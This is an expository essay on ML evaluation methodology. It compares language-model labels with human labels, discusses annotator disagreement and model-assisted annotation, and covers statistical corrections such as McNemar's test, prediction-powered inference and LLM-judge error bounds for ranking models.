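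These unequal gains changed the order of some models. On the original labels, EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet labels, scored 87.1% and the image-text model SigLIP2-g scored 86.7%. On the new labels, SigLIP2-g led by 89.0% to 88.2%. This resembles the reversals between synthetic and human labels, except that people supplied both sets. A network trained on ImageNet may learn which of several objects in an image is usually labelled, and this helps less when the test accepts any of them. The new annotators also saw suggestions from another image-text model, which could have favoured SigLIP2-g.

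A relabelled test is also just one source of labels, and another relabelling can give different results. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these labels with an earlier relabelling of the same photographs. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of the photographs. One put the error rate of the original labels at 11.1%, and the other put it at 15.7%.

Guo also found that label errors are concentrated among apparent model failures, so labels are worth rechecking when every model fails on an item. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels were marked wrong on the same 1,892 photographs. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object.

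Relabelling can also change rankings on tests for newer models. After *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models can tell if an object appears in a photograph, two versions of the model InternVL2.5 dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

### A case where the human labels were the weaker source

The clearest support for blaming the annotators comes from word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "study" means an investigation or the report on it. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers from each system against three versions of the human labels for 4,861 words.

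| System | Older labels | Labels revised in 2022 | Labels revised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2% | 88.1% | 90.7% |
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC, a specialised system | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH leads GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points on the older labels and trails it by 10.4 on the newest. The newest labels are biased towards language models, because the three lexicographers who revised them reviewed only words for which most versions of GPT-5.5 gave a different answer from the existing label. But GPT-5.5 already led by 5.7 points on the 2022 labels, which a linguist had corrected before these models existed, so the reversal doesn't depend on the latest revision.

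Philippov and colleagues then tested the training labels. They used GPT-5.5 to relabel SemCor, the human-labelled collection that most specialised systems train on, and it changed 21% of the labels. They retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else. All the test labels in the next table come from people.

| System | Older test labels: trained on human labels | Older test labels: trained on GPT-5.5 labels | 2022 test labels: trained on human labels | 2022 test labels: trained on GPT-5.5 labels |
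|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |

Systems trained on synthetic labels scored higher than those trained on human labels in every comparison, the opposite of the result for photographs of hardware in *E-Waste-Bench*. Imitating GPT-5.5 can't explain the gain, because GPT-5.5 wasn't used to make these test labels. The gain comes entirely from words used in a sense other than the first one listed in WordNet, the task's dictionary. Accuracy on these words rose by 12 to 18 points, while accuracy on words used in their first-listed sense fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points. SemCor's annotators had apparently chosen the first sense too often, and systems trained on their labels had learned to do the same.

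A strong model can therefore be a better source of training labels than people, and testing against human labels can reveal this. It does so here because the human test labels, though imperfect, don't share enough of the training labels' errors to hide the improvement.

### Why consistent labels are easier to learn

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) reports an apparently similar advantage for synthetic labels, on much weaker evidence. Cognitive distortions are habits of biased thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never get a job. The researchers used 2,530 messages to therapists that people had already labelled for ten types of distortion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o labelled each message five times, and the researchers kept labels that appeared in at least four runs.

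A small language model reached an F1 of 0.56 at naming the main distortion when trained on GPT-4's labels and 0.38 when trained on the human labels. But the researchers tested each version only on labels from its own source, so the results don't include either version's score on the other source's labels.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not directly comparable, so they correct F1 for chance with the formula for Cohen's kappa. The advantage remains, at 0.44 to 0.26. The correction accounts for differences in how common each label is, but each model is still tested against labels from its own source.

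Consistency alone could produce this result. GPT-4's five runs agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.78, whereas two human annotators agreed on only 33.7% of the messages they both labelled. Suppose annotators are interchangeable and label independently, and each picks class c for a given message with probability p(c). Two annotators then agree with probability Σp(c)², and the best possible guess matches one annotator's label with probability max p(c), which is at most the square root of that sum. Averaged over messages, even a perfect model could match at most √0.337, or about 58%, of one annotator's labels. This limit would not apply to a labeller that always gave the same message the same label.

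A labeller can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. For example, if it labelled every message over 100 words a distortion, a model could learn that rule exactly and score 100% on its labels. The researchers also dropped messages without a stable GPT label from both the training and test sets, which adds to GPT-4's advantage.

To check which labels were correct, three psychology experts, one of them a co-author of the study, compared GPT-4's label with the human label on 101 messages where the two differed. They didn't know which label was which. Each expert's choices were split almost evenly, and the experts agreed little with one another (kappa of 0.20). One rejected both labels 45% of the time. If GPT-4's labels were clearly more accurate, the experts should have preferred them on these messages. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) also found that people didn't prefer machine labels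 when language models predicted the emotions in a text without seeing the human labels.

### Students, language models and one senior researcher

A low score against human labels means less when the annotators were poorly prepared. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) asked 24 linguistics students to label sentences from TED talks. The students decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it conveyed a feeling (affect), judged a person's behaviour (judgement) or assessed a thing (appreciation). A senior researcher's labels for 440 of the sentences served as the standard. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

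| Raters | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 and the senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

On the three finer categories, the language models agree with the senior researcher more than the students do. But the comparison isn't fair, because the second row also counts disagreement between the two students, which lowers its values. A fairer test would compare each student with the researcher separately.

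Imamovic and colleagues write that the models come close to the senior researcher's level. Their figures give little support for this, since agreement with her never exceeds 0.47, and no second expert labelled the sentences to show how closely two experts would agree. They consider both the human and the machine labels too unreliable for training classifiers. The experiment does show that human labels can come from sources of very different quality, so a model that scored badly against these students' labels might still be a better annotator than the students.

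### When people legitimately differ

Some of the students' disagreements came from plain mistakes. One student, perhaps from tiredness, marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation. Other disagreements are harder to call errors, such as whether "We have knowledge" is a neutral statement or quiet praise, since it could be either.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes annotation errors from human label variation. Errors are slips, such as lapses of attention. Human label variation is the spread of labels that remains when annotators give their best judgement, because the item is ambiguous, the question is subjective or several answers are correct. For example, annotators may reasonably disagree about whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as a reply to "Everything ok?" A majority vote discards the minority's answer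 as if it were a slip.

Variation among labelers also means that no single accuracy is the right one. Suppose five people label 100 comments as toxic or not. They all agree on 50. On the other 50, the same three people always say "toxic" and the other two always say "not toxic". Models A and B both label the agreed comments correctly, but A calls all the contested ones toxic and B calls none of them toxic.

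| Test labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 50% |
| One of the five annotators, chosen at random | 80% | 70% |
| Either of the two dissenters | 50% | 100% |

The ranking reverses between the first row and the last, even though nobody made a mistake. A source gap measured against the majority would reflect a model's distance from only three of these five people. Plank therefore recommends publishing every annotator's labels and comparing a model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers, as Pavlovic and colleagues did with digits.

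Experts also disagree about labels. Three lexicographers reviewed disputed word senses for Philippov and colleagues, and all three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the words. When the researchers merged closely related senses, full agreement rose to 63.1%, so a good part of the disagreement came from overly fine distinctions in the dictionary.

### Are human labels the right standard?

Whether human labels can be wrong depends on what they are supposed to record. If a company wants to know whether users will find a reply helpful, it needs to predict human judgement. A careless annotator can misreport that judgement, and a small or unrepresentative group can distort it, but users as a whole can't be wrong about what they find helpful. A model that does well on synthetic labels but badly on a sound sample of human labels has therefore failed at this task, even if the synthetic labels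 are more consistent.

Other questions have an answer that doesn't depend on opinion. One snake photograph in ImageNet was labelled "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". The two species look almost identical to non-experts, so annotators could all have agreed on "horned viper" and been wrong.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the examples it checked from two logic datasets, which pair English sentences with logical formulas. Language models scored 11 to 23 points higher after the researchers corrected the answers. For such tasks, a derivation or calculation can settle a dispute that more votes can't. Experts' corrections need checking as well. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its revised answers for 100 school mathematics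 questions with an earlier expert revision. The two differed on one question, where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

*Position* (2026) makes the stronger claim that every ground truth is a human construction. People do choose the classes and decide what counts as evidence, but once they have agreed on what "sidewinder" means, the species of the snake in a photograph doesn't depend on their judgment.

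Many tasks have elements of both. The correct label for an MNIST digit could be the number its writer meant or the one most people see. A therapist would normally ask further questions before identifying a cognitive distortion, so the message alone may not contain the answer. If it doesn't, neither GPT-4's consistency nor a vote among annotators can supply it.

### Human labels made with a model's help

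The argument assumes that human labels reflect people's independent judgment, but annotators increasingly see a model's suggestion first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of these suggestions in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 themes such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, while others worked without any.

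| Model tested | F1 on labels from people working alone | F1 on labels from people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The two columns use the same model answers and differ only in the human labels. When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested themes, a majority of them chose about 40% of those themes. When the suggestions were on screen, a majority chose 81% to 87%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Annotators took longer with the suggestions, although part of the extra time went on answering a question about how useful the suggestions were.

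Assisted labels make the source gap look smaller. Llama's F1 against its own labels would be 1 by definition, so the gap is 0.56 with independent human labels but only 0.21 with the assisted labels. A developer who had only the assisted labels would conclude that people largely agree with Llama.

The same effect can reverse a comparison of training targets. In the invented example of 100 customer messages, model S, trained on the language model's labels, trails model H, trained on human labels, by 74% to 87% on the person's labels. Now let the test annotators see the language model's label and accept it on a share a of the 20 disputed messages, chosen at random. The expected scores become

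S: 74 + 12a and H: 87 − 10a

The model trained on synthetic labels (S) overtakes the model trained on human labels (H) once annotators accept more than 13/22, or about 59%, of the suggested labels that people working alone turn down. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators accepted at least two-thirds of such suggestions from GPT-4. At that rate, S would still rank first on a test whose labels all come from people.

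Showing annotators suggestions from a model other than the one being tested is only partly safer. Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its score against independent human labels, so annotators who follow GPT-4's suggestions would probably raise Llama's score too.

A model's suggestion can also correct an annotator's oversight. In earlier work on ImageNet by Volkov's group, annotators reconsidered difficult photographs where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and in about half the cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own. They could look at the photograph again to see whether the object was there, but the New York themes can't be checked this way. People working alone assigned the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions assigned it to 19, and there is no way to tell from the quotations which count is right.

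## How the mismatch is measured and corrected

After choosing a human standard and collecting labels from people working alone, a developer still needs to know whether synthetic test labels would change the ranking of the models being compared, and how many human labels it takes to find out.

### What each measure leaves out

The disagreement rate, the share of all items in the disagreement set, only limits how far the margin between two models can move. At a rate of 10%, the margin can move by at most 20 points, but the rate does not indicate which models gain.

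Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it depends on class frequencies. With 90% agreement, κ is 0.80 if both sources use two classes equally often. If each source marks 5% of the items as complaints, the same 90% agreement gives a κ of −0.05, because the sources never mark the same item as a complaint. In both cases, the margin can change by at most 20 points.

A source gap describes one model, so it is more useful for comparisons. But a gap of zero can mean that the model matches the synthetic label on half of the disagreement set and the human label on the other half, or, with three or more classes, that it matches neither. The gap also can't show which source is right.

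Splitting the results by annotator agreement helps with that last problem. If a reversal persists on images that every annotator read the same way, as it did for two of the three networks in the digit experiment, ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. But a few annotators can agree by luck even on an ambiguous image. If 80% of people would read a digit as a 7 and 20% as a 1, six randomly chosen people will all say 7 about 26% of the time.

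The same luck affects scores that compare whole distributions, such as the KL divergence. A model that gives the correct probabilities for that digit, 0.8 and 0.2, still has a divergence of 0.22 from six unanimous votes. These scores can reveal overconfidence that accuracy does not show, but with few votes per item even the best possible model scores above zero.

### Equal agreement, opposite effects

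In an invented example, people label 1,000 items, each as one of two classes. Model A is right on 850 items and model B on 820, so A leads by 3 percentage points. The models disagree on 200 items, called "contested" here. Two synthetic labellers, P and Q, each mislabel 100 of the 1,000 items.

| Items | Number | Errors by P | Errors by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 115 | 40 | 10 |
| Only B is right | 85 | 10 | 40 |
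| A and B give the same answer | 800 | 50 | 50 |

On P's labels, A matches 115 − 40 + 10 = 85 of the contested items and B matches the other 115, so B leads by 3 points, reversing the ranking on human labels. On Q's labels, A matches 145 and B matches 55, so A leads by 9 points, three times its lead on human labels. Both labellers agree with the human labels on 90% of the items, and both have a κ of 0.80 if the classes and the errors are evenly balanced.

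Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge agrees with the true scores at a rate r, its score for a model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, the judge's ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Leading models often differ by a percentage point or two, so guaranteeing their ranking would require agreement above 99%.

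Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the whole ranking reverses. It occurs in a two-class task when every model is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other items too. Each model then agrees with the judge when both are right or both are wrong, so its judged score is the judge's accuracy plus the model's own error rate. With a judge that is 80% accurate, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 95%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 90%. Real models are rarely right everywhere the judge is, but the ranking of ten leading models on the multiple-choice test MMLU still changed a great deal when Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the test, as the answer key.

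### Labelling only the contested items

Since items on which A and B give the same answer can't affect the margin, people need to label only the contested ones. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard test for this kind of data, McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one model gets right:

χ² = (items only A gets right − items only B gets right)² / (sum of the two)

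For the counts 115 and 85, χ² is 900/200 = 4.5, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. That result involved some luck, because a test of 1,000 items has only about a 57% chance (its power) of detecting a true margin of 3 points.

The number of items needed for a power of 80% at the 5% level is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − m²) / m²

where m is the true margin and d is the share of items that exactly one model gets right. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With m = 0.03 and d = 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1991 / 0.0009, or about 1,700 test items. The models differ on a fifth of these, so people have to label some 350. With more than two classes, both models can be wrong in different ways, and such an item costs a label without affecting the margin.

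If the developer ignored the pairing and compared the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples, the same power would take about 2,400 labelled items rather than 350. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from pairing "free", since models tend to get the same questions wrong, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing for the same reason. The 350 labels give only the margin, though. Finding either model's accuracy would also require labels for items on which the models agree.

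Many tests are too small to reliably detect the differences that researchers report on them. Card and colleagues estimated that MRPC, a test of paraphrase recognition with 1,725 items, could reliably detect only improvements of about 1.6 points or more over the best system of the time. Papers claimed improvements on it that averaged 0.6 points. A statistically significant result from a test this small tends to exaggerate the true difference and sometimes has the wrong sign.

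A shift caused by the label source can be easier to establish than the human ranking. Using labeller P's labels instead of human labels changes the margin by 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on 1,700 items. The human margin is only 3 points, but its standard error is almost the same. A developer could be nearly certain that P's labels distort the comparison and still be unsure which model scores higher on human labels.

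### Why more seeds can't replace more test items

The spread of scores across seeds leaves out the luck of the draw in choosing test items. If K seeds are averaged on n test items, the variance of the margin is roughly

V(items)/n + V(seeds)/K + V(mixed)/(n × K)

V(items) reflects how much the average margin varies between items, and V(seeds) reflects how much the overall margin varies between training runs. V(mixed) reflects the remaining variation, such as when a seed happens to do well on a particular item. Adding seeds shrinks V(seeds) and V(mixed) but doesn't change V(items).

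Suppose the three variances are 0.15, 0.0001 and 0.05, and the test has 373 items, as in the digit experiment. The standard error of the margin is then 2.1 points with six seeds and 2.0 with 600. Doubling the number of test items while keeping six seeds lowers it to 1.5.

Miller makes the same separation for language models whose answers vary from one run to the next. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, repeating every question can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, and the rest depends on which questions are in the test. Related questions increase the uncertainty further. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Several photographs of one object, or several comments by one user, would need the same adjustment.

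### Correcting a synthetic margin with a random human sample

The paired comparison uses no synthetic labels, but a developer who has many can also use them with the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which works for averages and many other quantities. The developer computes an estimate from the synthetic labels, estimates its error on a small random sample that people have also labelled, and subtracts that error.

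For a difference in accuracy, let u be 1 for an item if only A matches the synthetic label, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Let v be the same quantity for the human label. There are N items with synthetic labels only and n items with both. The estimated human margin is

(mean of u over the N items) − (mean of u − v over the n items)

The average of u is the synthetic margin, and the average of u − v is the difference between the two models' source gaps, so on average the subtraction leaves the human margin. This holds however bad the labeller is. It does require that the human-labelled items are a random sample from the same population, and that nobody tuned the labeller or the models on them. The standard error is

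√(Var(u)/N + Var(u − v)/n)

Suppose labeller P has labelled 20,000 items, and A trails by 3 points on them. Another 1,000 random items have both synthetic and human labels, with the counts in the table above. (People again need to label only the 200 contested items, since u and v are both 0 on the others.) On this sample the synthetic margin is −3 points and the human margin is +3, so the correction term is −3 − 3 = −6. Subtracting it from the margin on the 20,000 items gives an estimate of −3 − (−6) = +3 points, which puts A ahead.

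In this case the 20,000 synthetic labels were worthless. The standard error is 1.44 points, against 1.41 for the human labels alone. P agrees with people on 90% of all items but mislabels 50 of the 200 contested ones, and only those count. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this known weakness by adapting to the quality of the synthetic labels. For an average like this one, it amounts to taking a weighted mean of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate, with a weight of

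λ = Cov(u, v) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(u))

on the corrected one. Here λ is 0.48 and the standard error falls to 1.23 points, as if there had been about 1,320 human-labelled items instead of 1,000. A labeller that erred on 10 of the contested items instead of 50 would raise that to about 4,400.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this saving when the aim is to estimate one model's accuracy. No unbiased method can reduce the number of randomly sampled human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation across items between the model's true scores and the judge's scores. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

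An invented example shows where the limit comes from. In a two-class task, a model and a judge are each right on 90% of items. The judge catches all the model's mistakes, so its own errors all fall on correct answers. It therefore fails 20% of the answers, half of them wrongly, and ρ² is 0.44. Even in this favourable case, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's grades are about as informative as 1,800 human labels alone.

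In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the factor stayed below two except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer helped somewhat, but the limit still held for models stronger than the judge.

The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. The limit it sets on label savings varies with how accurate the judge is relative to the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels, so the limit is less restrictive wherever checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For a margin between two models, the judge's accuracy on the contested items is what matters, and its overall accuracy may not reveal this.

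### Why a correction may not carry over to another model

The 6-point correction above belongs to models A and B. It is tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them, and an old formula from epidemiology does this:

corrected accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong.

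Models S and H from the two-by-two table show how large the error can be when one model's score is corrected with rates measured on another. The language model labels 72 of H's 87 right answers as right and 8 of its 13 wrong answers as wrong, which gives a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 62%. S scores 86% on the language model's labels, and the formula turns this into a corrected accuracy of 107% when it uses H's rates. S's accuracy on human labels is 74%. Neither rate fits S, because S has learned the labeller's mistakes, and both differences inflate its corrected score. The language model labels 70 of S's 74 right answers as right, a sensitivity of 95%, and only 10 of its 26 wrong answers as wrong, a specificity of 38%.

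Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out the error exactly. If θ is a model's true success rate, the corrected score is off by

[θ × (its sensitivity − the reused sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (the reused specificity − its specificity)] / (reused sensitivity + reused specificity − 1)

The ranking of two models reverses when the weaker model's error exceeds the stronger model's by more than the true difference between them. S has an error of 33 points and H has none, which is enough to reverse their true difference of 13 points.

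This can happen without imitation. Ameur and colleagues assume a judge that treats all AI agents alike but grades some sequences of actions less accurately than others. The judge's error rate is then different for agents that tend to produce long sequences. In an earlier analysis, which they cite but did not rerun, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest sequences and 18% to 48% among the longest.

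In 250 simulations of four agents, the reused correction never ranked the agents correctly, even when the judge's average error rates were known exactly. Its largest bias was 24.5 points. The bias stayed below 0.3 points when people checked a random sample of each agent's own work, with known probabilities of selection. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each type of sequence was a poor substitute. With 48 types, 600 labels adequately covered only about a fifth of an agent's work, and 4,800 covered four-fifths. These results come from partly artificial data, and there has not yet been a trial with real agents and live judges.

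Even unbiased estimates don't settle the order of closely matched models, so Ameur and colleagues report a set of possible ranks for each model. Suppose the data show that X beats Z but don't establish the order of X and Y or of Y and Z. Then X may rank first or second, Y anywhere from first to third, and Z second or third. A single ranked list would have to order both unsettled pairs without evidence. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models shown to beat it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number it is shown to beat. In a simulation where each model's success rate was known only to within a range, the sets contained all the true ranks in all 1,000 runs. Ranking by the middle of each range never gave the correct order.

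### What different corrections assume about the judge

Other methods model the judge's errors directly, and their assumptions matter more than their formulas. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model's failure rate is below a limit, while *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the failure rate itself. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines when judges can rank models without human labels.

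| Method | Human labels needed | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A small set for the model being tested | The error rates in that set also apply to the rest of the model's answers |
| *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* | The same | The same, and the true error rates lie within ranges estimated from the human labels |
| Vossler and colleagues | None | The error rates are the same for every model, or vary by an amount the user specifies |

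Feng and colleagues convert the limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on how often the judge flags its answers. If the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers, a model at a 25% failure limit will have 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of its answers flagged. The flagged rate must therefore be below 30%, by a margin that grows when there are few human labels. They also derive a condition for when this method beats using the human labels alone. For a model with a true failure rate of 15%, a judge with rates of 90% and 10% doesn't meet the condition, while one with 95% and 5% does. Prediction-powered inference usually had more statistical power in their experiments, but their method has the advantage of showing clearly how good the judge is.

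The constrained-likelihood method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* finds the failure rate and the judge's two error rates that make all the observed labels most probable. It restricts each error rate to a 75% interval computed from the human-labelled items. This prevents implausible estimates when those items are few, but adds some bias if the true rate lies outside the interval. The improvement over other methods was modest, with mean squared error falling by up to about 9%, or 30% when the items were first grouped by the judge's confidence. This tradeoff is worse for ranking models than for evaluating a single model, because the bias may differ between two models that are only a point apart.

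Vossler and colleagues find a sharp difference between judging with two grades and judging with three. When a judge grades pass or fail and has the same error rates for every model, the share of passing grades it gives is a linear function of the true pass rate. The judge therefore ranks the models correctly as long as it does better than chance, even if its error rates are unknown.

With three grades that is no longer true. Suppose a judge gives model X grades of 1, 2 and 3 on 30%, 60% and 10% of items, and model Y on 50%, 10% and 40%. If the judge makes no mistakes, Y is better, with an average of 1.9 against 1.8. If the judge instead gives the lowest grade to 30% of answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other mistakes, X is better, with a true average of 2.06 against 1.94. Each kind of judge treats the two models alike, and both produce the same grades, so no amount of judged data can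 show which model is better.

They therefore recommend varying the assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. It barely changed on three of five benchmarks. On MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH, letting the judge's errors differ widely between models lowered the correlation with the original ranking to 0.77 and 0.86, respectively. Their ranges for each model's rank were meant to contain the correct rank 95% of the time. On Omni-MATH they did so 74% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary bootstrap intervals.

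Equal error rates are least plausible in the comparison between model S and model H. Vossler and colleagues exclude cases where a judge grades its own answers. A model trained on the judge's labels has much the same advantage, so it would need to be excluded too.

Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven language models grade each item ten times. On the benchmark's balanced half, the ten grades carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that grades an item wrong tends to grade it wrong every time.

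### Tests for replacing an annotator

A developer may prefer to check in advance whether a language model labels as well as a person. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025, excludes one human annotator at a time and checks whether the language model agrees with the remaining annotators as well as the excluded one does, within a small margin. All the annotators must have labelled the same items, which is rare in crowdsourced data.

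*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the language model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. By default, the model passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha must be reliably above 0.56.

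CIFAR-10H provides a check on the test because its photographs also have the original CIFAR-10 labels. The average annotator matched those labels 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of language model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because random labels began to pass in their simulations once alpha fell below 0.1.

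Passing the test still doesn't guarantee that a ranking will hold. The test measures average agreement with people, and labellers P and Q agree with people equally often but have opposite effects. If individual annotators also matched the consensus on about 90% of items, both labellers could pass. The procedure doesn't involve the models that will later be compared, so it can't detect whether one of them shares the labeller's mistakes.

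The test also replaces one label in three, whereas a synthetic test set replaces them all. When three people label an item, the majority can outvote one person's mistake, but when a language model labels the whole test set alone, there are no other labels to outvote its mistakes.
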